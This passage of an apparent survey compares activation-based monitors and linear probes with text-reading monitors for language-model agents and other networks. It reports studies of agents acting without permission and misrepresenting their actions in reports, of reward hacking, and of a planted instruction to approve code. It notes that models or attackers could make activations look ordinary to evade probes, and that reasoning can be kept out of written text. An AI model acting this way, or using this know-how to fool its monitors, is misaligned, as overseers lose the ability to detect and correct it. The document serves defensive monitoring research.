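Some of the models reasoned in vectors instead of words. A monitor trained on text translations of those vectors matched the probe on mathematics but not on the everyday questions. The type of task therefore mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning down. The researchers had trained the models to follow hints, which may have made the behaviour more regular and so easier to detect.

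A probe can also do well by detecting the type of task, if agents misbehave more on some types than on others. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, guard against this by comparing cases only within the same task template and model. Each task comes in two versions that differ in one fact, such as a policy line that allows or forbids an action. The training data include cases where the agent took the same action with permission, so the probe can't succeed by detecting the action alone.

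One study tested four open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b). One task was to predict whether an agent that had broken the rules would misrepresent its actions in its report. When the agent was under no pressure to hide its reasoning, a simple text classifier trained on the same cases scored 0.76 and the probe scored 0.67. In separate results for three of the models, text also did better on Gemma and gpt-oss. Combining text and internals gave an AUROC 0.04 lower than text alone, so the black-to-white boost was negative.

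The result changed when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. In those runs, the internal forecast was 0.16 better than that of a language model that read the reasoning. This is good evidence that internal data helps when the text is deliberately uninformative. But a model or an attacker can also make activations look ordinary, so this advantage may not hold against attempts to evade the probe.

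### Changing the context but not the model

Oldfield and colleagues asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. Their monitor is a small set of extra weights attached to the model itself. These weights switch on only after the conversation ends, so the monitor can read the stored values but can't change the answer. It then predicts whether the model's answer would have been different without a hint.

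An initial test confirmed that the monitors could read information present only in the activations. The test added a fixed random vector to the model's activations, with a randomly chosen positive or negative sign. The monitors learned to report the sign, which could not be inferred from the text.

The main test compares the original monitor with separate monitors trained on altered replays of each conversation. One replay added a system prompt, another pasted the whole conversation into a single message, and a third paraphrased the user's text. All the monitors had the same design and training settings, and all used the labels from the original run. If the original monitor still does better, the reason has to be the context in which the model computed its activations. The table gives the AUROCs.

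| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay as a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the two answer scores | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run was always best, but it never beat the strongest replay by more than 0.014. On the smaller Gemma model, the lead could be due to chance. The last row uses no trained monitor. It uses the difference between the model's scores for its two possible answers in the original run, on the assumption that if the hinted answer scored only slightly higher, the model would probably have chosen the other one without the hint.

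The simple answer-score gap is less reliable than those results suggest. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on questions where paraphrasing changed what the model would have answered without the hint than on the rest. The original-run monitor also did worse on these questions, but it still had the highest average on every model, often by a wider margin than before. The answer-score gap also varied widely between models in a second task, where an agent reviewed code containing a planted instruction to approve it. It was 0.38 behind the original-run monitor on one model and 0.02 ahead on another, though the 0.02 lead could be chance.

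The results show that an operator who has the model's weights and keeps the transcripts can run them through the model later and lose very little. All the replays went through the same model, so every monitor in the main comparison had the benefit of its weights, and the study is not evidence against internal monitors in general. However, Oldfield and colleagues cite other recent work in which predictors that used activations were no better than text-only ones.

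### Explanations of activations in English

A probe gives a score but no reason for it. A natural language autoencoder is meant to provide a reason. It consists of two models, one trained to describe an activation vector in English and the other trained to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original.

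In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that this training doesn't ensure that the descriptions rule out false claims. A description can be good enough to rebuild the vector while getting an important detail wrong. To test this, Denamganaï used the rebuilding model to check which of two descriptions gave a vector closer to the original.

The judge preferred the true description to descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the true description with one claim changed to something false, the judge preferred the true one only 60.2% of the time in a test with 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with guessing. A person would probably do no better because, unlike the judge, they can't compare each description with the real activations.

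A private code shared by the models is unlikely to be the explanation, because the rebuilt vectors changed only slightly when Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions.

All the false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Denamganaï argues that an internal monitor can beat a text monitor only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle, such as what the model intends, but the experiment didn't test any of those. The argument also doesn't account for the text monitor's running cost and skill, since a cheap one may get a claim wrong even when the transcript settles it. The evidence comes from a draft paper, covers one pair of models, and concerns written explanations. A probe trained to separate true from false cases has the kind of training that Denamganaï finds missing.

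### How early the alarm comes

An early alarm is most valuable when the output causes immediate harm, such as when an agent deletes a file. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in how its work is scored instead of doing the task well. They trained one version of each model on ordinary examples and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart at every token.

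The timing depended on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was high early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose towards the end. In Falcon3 7B, it rose late when few training examples showed reward hacking and was steadier when many did. These patterns stayed the same for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens.

A high score at the start is not clear evidence of early warning. The classifier learned to tell versions of the model apart, so the score may reflect which version it was reading, not whether the model had begun to cheat on this task. The monitor also based its decision on the average over the whole reasoning or answer. GPT-4o judged the finished answers only to supply the correct labels, so nobody measured how much sooner the probe could raise an alarm than a text monitor reading the same words as they appeared.

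Fayyazi and colleagues compared internal and text-based monitors on agents that act without permission. Right after an agent had read the fact that made an action forbidden, the internal monitor predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.58. This was 0.034 higher than the trained text classifier and 0.065 higher than the language model reading the agent's reasoning. Both differences were statistically significant, but an AUROC of 0.58 is too close to chance for a useful alarm.

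Two actions before the violation, while the agent was writing out its plan, the forecast from text scored 0.05 higher than the forecast from internals. Just before the forbidden action, the forecast from internals reached 0.94, but the language model reading the reasoning scored 0.022 higher, and the trained text classifier matched the internals. So the internals gave a better forecast than text only when that forecast was still too poor to act on.

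An alarm at that last moment can still prevent harm, because the system can hold the action until the monitor has finished. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a gate that makes the agent redo the first flagged action with its activations pushed away from the violation, and sends later flagged actions to an approver. On Gemma, in situations where the agent had previously broken the rules, the gate cut violations from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all its authorised work. The approver was simulated and always applied the correct rule, whereas a busy person might make mistakes. A text monitor could trigger the same gate but would cost more to run.

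### The saving in computation

The clearest advantage of internal monitors is that they use much less computation than monitors that read text. Fayyazi and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a hundred-millionth as much computation as the agent, and a billionth as much as the language model that reads the agent's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that text monitors use orders of magnitude more computation than their probes. Mainly for this reason, they recommend probes for any risky deployment, but they warn that false alarms may still be a problem in practice.

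Internal monitoring saves time when the comparison step is fast, but not every internal monitor has a fast one. In the tests by Pinconschi and colleagues, SelfChecker took about 32 minutes to prepare for the photograph classifier and another 23 to check the test images. Prophecy took two minutes and 26 seconds for both steps. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) introduced DeepInfer and reports that it was about 3.3 times as fast as SelfChecker on small networks.

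Probes can also check more of an agent's work, because they take so little compute that an operator can run them on every step. In one of the BashArena comparisons, the Kimi K3 monitor scored only every fourth step, and a harmful action can easily fall between two such checks.

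## What tight coupling costs

### Access, layers and serving software

An engineer needs access to a network's weights or activations to build an internal monitor, and many engineers don't have it. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries, for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). Four of them could see only a network's inputs and outputs. One said that a supplier would not disclose the details. When that network made a mistake, its users could not tell whether it had misread an object or planned badly. Customers who use a commercial language model over the internet usually can't see its internal data either.

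The engineer then has to choose a layer. Researchers found no layer that worked best everywhere, whether they recorded on/off patterns or drew boxes, so engineers usually build a monitor for each candidate layer and compare them on labelled examples. With 80 layers to choose from, one may score best by chance, so the engineer needs to test the final choice on fresh data.

The serving software has to change too. It normally overwrites a layer's values once later layers no longer need them, so someone has to add code that copies the values out or calculates the monitor's score before that happens, and keep that code working through every update. If the operator has split the model across several chips, parts of one layer's vector may also be on different chips.

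### Computation and storage

Suppose a language model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 values per token at two bytes per value. Saving everything takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

per token, or about 1.3 megabytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes, and a service that processes 1,000 tokens per second would fill about 113 terabytes a day.

Most monitors need only a small part of this data. One layer produces 16 kilobytes per token, and a linear probe doesn't have to save even that. It can score each token as it appears, add the score to a running total and discard the values. This takes about 16,000 operations per token, while running a model of this shape takes more than 100 billion. The probes for Gemini need little compute for the same reason.

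An operator who may want to investigate a conversation later can save the text instead of the activations. A thousand tokens of text take about 4 kilobytes, and the replay tests by Oldfield and colleagues suggest that activations recomputed from the text are almost as useful as the originals. The operator can also run the saved text through a new version of the model to train a new probe.

A car has much less computing power to spare than a data centre. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said a monitor in a car has to use very little memory and computation, and might need its own device. Range checks use little enough of both, but a monitor that compares each input with thousands of stored patterns may not. The check also has to finish before the car acts on the network's output.

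### Sharing a computer with the network

A separate device also helps with freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in a less critical component can't disturb a more critical one. If the network can't meet a safety standard by itself, engineers often assign the safety requirement to the monitor. A functional safety manager told the interviewers that such mixed systems need safe communication and memory protection.

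Internal monitors make this harder because they have to read the network's memory, yet a runaway calculation in the network must not overwrite the monitor's recorded ranges or use up the time the monitor needs for its check. Moving the monitor to its own device removes much of this risk, but the network then has to send its activations to that device. The landing monitor that reads about 100,000 values per image would need only about 2 megabytes per second at ten images per second. Sending the activations from all 80 layers of the language model would take 1.3 gigabytes for every 1,000 tokens.

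### Validating the monitor

A monitor that carries a safety requirement needs evidence that it works. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level E up to level A. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function beside it meets only level C. This saves effort as long as the monitor is much easier to verify than the function. But a simple range check may not be enough to tell whether a neural network's output is safe. Fenn and colleagues note that engineers can add more monitoring, but this risks making the monitor itself complex and hard to verify.

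The arithmetic of a linear probe is easy to verify, but whether its weights separate dangerous cases from safe ones depends on data, just as the network's accuracy does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, expect that testing monitors based on confidence measures will take more diverse data than validating the network did, and possibly more of it.

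One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that the car safety standard ISO 26262 gives guidance on acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. Five practitioners had trouble defining what a monitor should measure.

There are also few published tests of internal monitors in live production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report tests in live production. The review covers every kind of monitoring, so fewer than nine of these may involve internal monitors.

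### Why a reference goes stale

An engineer does most of this work once, but has to repeat several parts of it whenever the network changes. One such change is swapping the two middle neurons, along with their weights, in the three-neuron network that computes the gap between two readings.

| Readings | Output of both networks | Original activations | Activations after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
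| 3 and 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The output neuron adds the two activations, so their order doesn't affect the answer. But it does affect a monitor that recorded a range of 0 to 5 for the first neuron and only 0 for the second. On the swapped network, this monitor raises false alarms for some ordinary activations and accepts some unfamiliar ones. Testing the outputs would not reveal the problem, because both networks give the same output for every input.

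A layer of 40 neurons has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, all of which can produce the same outputs. Retraining the network from new random weights is unlikely to reproduce the old order. The scale of the values can also change. If the weights into the first neuron double and the weight out of it halves, the output stays the same, but readings of 4 and 1 now produce an activation of 6, which is outside the recorded range.

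Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it is less likely to shuffle neurons, but it can rotate the direction that represents a feature. Suppose a probe with the weights (2, −1) scores the activations (3, 0) as 6. If fine-tuning rotates every activation vector by 90 degrees, (3, 0) becomes (0, 3). Later layers can adjust so that the model's answers stay the same, but the old probe now scores these activations as −3. A new probe with the weights (1, 2) would again give 6, because the information is still there.

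### Old probes on updated models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the probes fixed while the models went through up to 12 updates. Some updates only quantized the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a small trained correction to the weights. An operator can keep this correction separate or merge it into the weights.

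| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, but the exact percentages are less certain. The merged versions nearly repeat the separate ones, so the 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only eight distinct training runs, each tested with several probes, layers and samples of the training data.

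The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The next table covers all the updates together, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
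| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

AUROC can again be misleading, since the probe for high-stakes situations lost only 0.014 in AUROC but nearly 12 percentage points in detection rate. The detection figure assumes that the operator resets the threshold after the update. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the false alarm rate could change too.

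Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without erasing it. Duan also tried a repair that needs no new labels. The operator runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that converts the new activations back into the old ones. In the example with the 90-degree turn, a text that used to produce (1, 0) now produces (0, 1), and one that used to produce (0, 1) now produces (−1, 0). The matrix

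A = [0 1; −1 0]

turns both back. It also turns (0, 3) back into (3, 0), so the old probe gives a score of 6 again.

In a trial with 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair and the method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70. But the probes for personal information returned to about their original AUROC, scoring between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The repair requires the operator to keep the old model, or at least its activations for the texts used to fit the matrix.

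*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning text vectors by about one degree reduced a safety classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence dropped by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so an operator watching the confidence scores might have noticed little. The researchers disturbed the vectors artificially rather than testing a real model update. A one-degree turn should not ruin a classifier with a flat boundary unless nearly all the texts lie very close to that boundary, so the result may not apply to other classifiers.

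*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a much better outcome for probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The study followed four base models to their successors, including chat models and reasoning models trained on another model's answers. A rotation can leave a probe's score unchanged. For example, if a model has four activations and the probe reads only the first two, a rotation that mixes only the other two doesn't affect the score. The amount of change inside a model therefore doesn't show whether a probe still works, so the operator has to test the probe on labelled examples.

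Duan suggests a way to decide which probes to test first. A statistical model predicted each probe's loss from facts available before the update, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For kinds of update left out of its training data, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For a language model left out of that data, it was barely better than the averages.

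### Rebuilding and testing again

Rebuilding the reference is quick for many monitors. Yahiaoui and colleagues built a complete set of boxes in 60 seconds, and an operator who checks answers against a trusted copy has to replace only that copy. Rules take longer to rebuild if a solver has to prove them again.

Testing the rebuilt monitor can take much longer. Gao calculates that a threshold for a 0.05% false alarm rate requires about 6,000 independent safe tasks, all run on the new version of the model. A company that updates its model every week would need new results every week. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that recalibrating a threshold after every model change may be impractical for some applications.

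They also describe a method that avoids this kind of coupling. It makes random changes to the parts of an input that most affect the answer, runs the network on each altered version, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the answer stays the same for 90 of 100 versions, the confidence is 0.9. The method treats the network as a black box, so it suits systems with frequent updates, but this example takes 100 extra runs for one decision. It also can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because a network may give the same wrong answer to all the altered versions.

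### Failing together

A monitor is most useful when it works in the cases where the network fails. Suppose a network is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and its monitor misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, one decision in 100,000 is an undetected error. If half of the network's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, the rate rises to about one in 2,000. Even if only 1% of the errors have such a cause, the rate is about one in 50,000, twice what it would be if the misses were independent.

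Several causes of this kind can make an internal monitor fail along with the network it checks. A processor fault can corrupt both if they run on the same chip. If the network doesn't respond to a pedestrian at all, its later layers may contain nothing for the monitor to find, just as the landing monitor had nothing to check when noise hid the runway. And if neither the network's training data nor the monitor's recordings include snow, both may fail when it snows.

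Bloomfield and colleagues list these common causes among the objections a safety argument must address. They suggest giving the monitor a different type of input or running it on a different computer. Otherwise, the engineer can accept some dependence and allow for it when calculating confidence in the system. An internal monitor can run on a different computer, but it can't use a different type of input because it works by reading the network's own values.

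### Guards that assume little about the network

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers should trust a learned component as little as possible. Testing alone can't show that a critical system fails less than once in a billion demands. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on a thorough understanding of the system, which nobody has for a large neural network. The alternative is to surround the network with simpler guards. For example, if an AI-steered drone is safe anywhere inside a block of airspace, conventional navigation software can check its position and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. That guard stays valid no matter how often the developers retrain the network.

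Their argument is stronger if failures have many rare causes. Suppose a system fails once in a million demands, and all the faults responsible are equally common. A billion demands will reveal practically all of the faults if there are 100, but only about 1% of them if there are 100,000. With 100,000 faults, a monitor that learns from past failures would have examples of very few of the failures still to come.

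Bloomfield and Rushby object in particular to safeguards inside a language model, because these depend on the same internal picture of the situation as the model's answers and so offer no protection when that picture is wrong. They accept that such safeguards may help, but say that nobody can assure the benefit. They are also cautious about separate systems, because no feasible test can prove that two systems fail independently. Some situations are hard for any system. Few test sets would have included, for example, a San Francisco accident in which a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian beneath a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the person along the road.

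The main reply is that a guard like the drone's needs a definition of safe output that a program can check. Bloomfield and Rushby state this condition themselves in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), and they acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check when a language model does general office work. For example, a model can produce the same rewritten essay for a non-native speaker and for a plagiarist. A guard for such tasks probably has to use AI as well, so it lacks the strong assurance that made the drone's guard attractive.

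Many systems fall between these extremes. A conventional emergency brake can stop a self-driving car before it hits something in front, but braking doesn't prevent all of the 37 categories of accident that one study identified among human drivers. A conventional program can check some of a language model's work, such as a schedule or computer code with a precise specification. The case for simple guards is strong when someone can write down what a safe output is, but in other cases an internal monitor may be worth its drawbacks even without strong assurance.

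### Designs that lower the cost

A stable monitoring interface could make access easier and reduce retraining. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to provide programming interfaces through which customers can attach their own checks. They have external guards in mind, but a developer could offer something similar for activations. With each new version of a model, the developer could supply a matrix like the one in Duan's repair, so that customers' existing probes keep working. A supplier that wants to protect its designs could provide only the monitor's scores. Duan's results make the matrix approach plausible for small models, but they don't show that one matrix would work for every customer's probe.

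Another design places a simple, independent checker beside the internal monitor. Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects its operation when it nears its safety limits, and a simpler shutdown system shuts it down if both fail. Engineers need strong assurance only for the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of disruptive, expensive shutdowns.

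An internal monitor could do the same job as the limitation system. Suppose a delivery robot would leave its permitted area 100 times a year, and the internal monitor catches 80 of these cases early enough for a gentle correction. A conventional boundary check then stops the robot only the other 20 times. If an update leaves the internal monitor out of date, the robot makes more emergency stops but stays inside the boundary. However, each layer adds false alarms, and one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees complained that a second check lowers the performance of the whole system.

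Developers could also build models to be monitored from the start. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, November 2026) proposes a way to do this, in response to models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A general "commander" module would process each token first. A router would then send the token to a general module or to specialist modules for dangerous subjects such as virology and hacking, and a final module would combine the results. Smaller units inside the commander would specialise in skills such as deception and long-term planning.

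The monitor would read which modules and units are active. Activity in the virology module alone might only mean that a student is asking about vaccines, so Watts and Sokol would look for dangerous knowledge together with deception or planning. The labels would also make staleness less of a problem if later training keeps skills in their assigned modules. To keep them there, developers would label the training data by subject, send each example to the matching module, and limit what the other modules learn from it.

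The skills may still leak into shared parts of the model, or the model may combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one. The design also requires changes to the first and most expensive stage of training. Watts and Sokol point to a related method that needed about 6% more computing and hope for a similar figure. They propose five experiments but have run none. In the hardest one, researchers would penalise a small model for using a labelled module, then check whether it loses the skill or learns to perform it outside the module.
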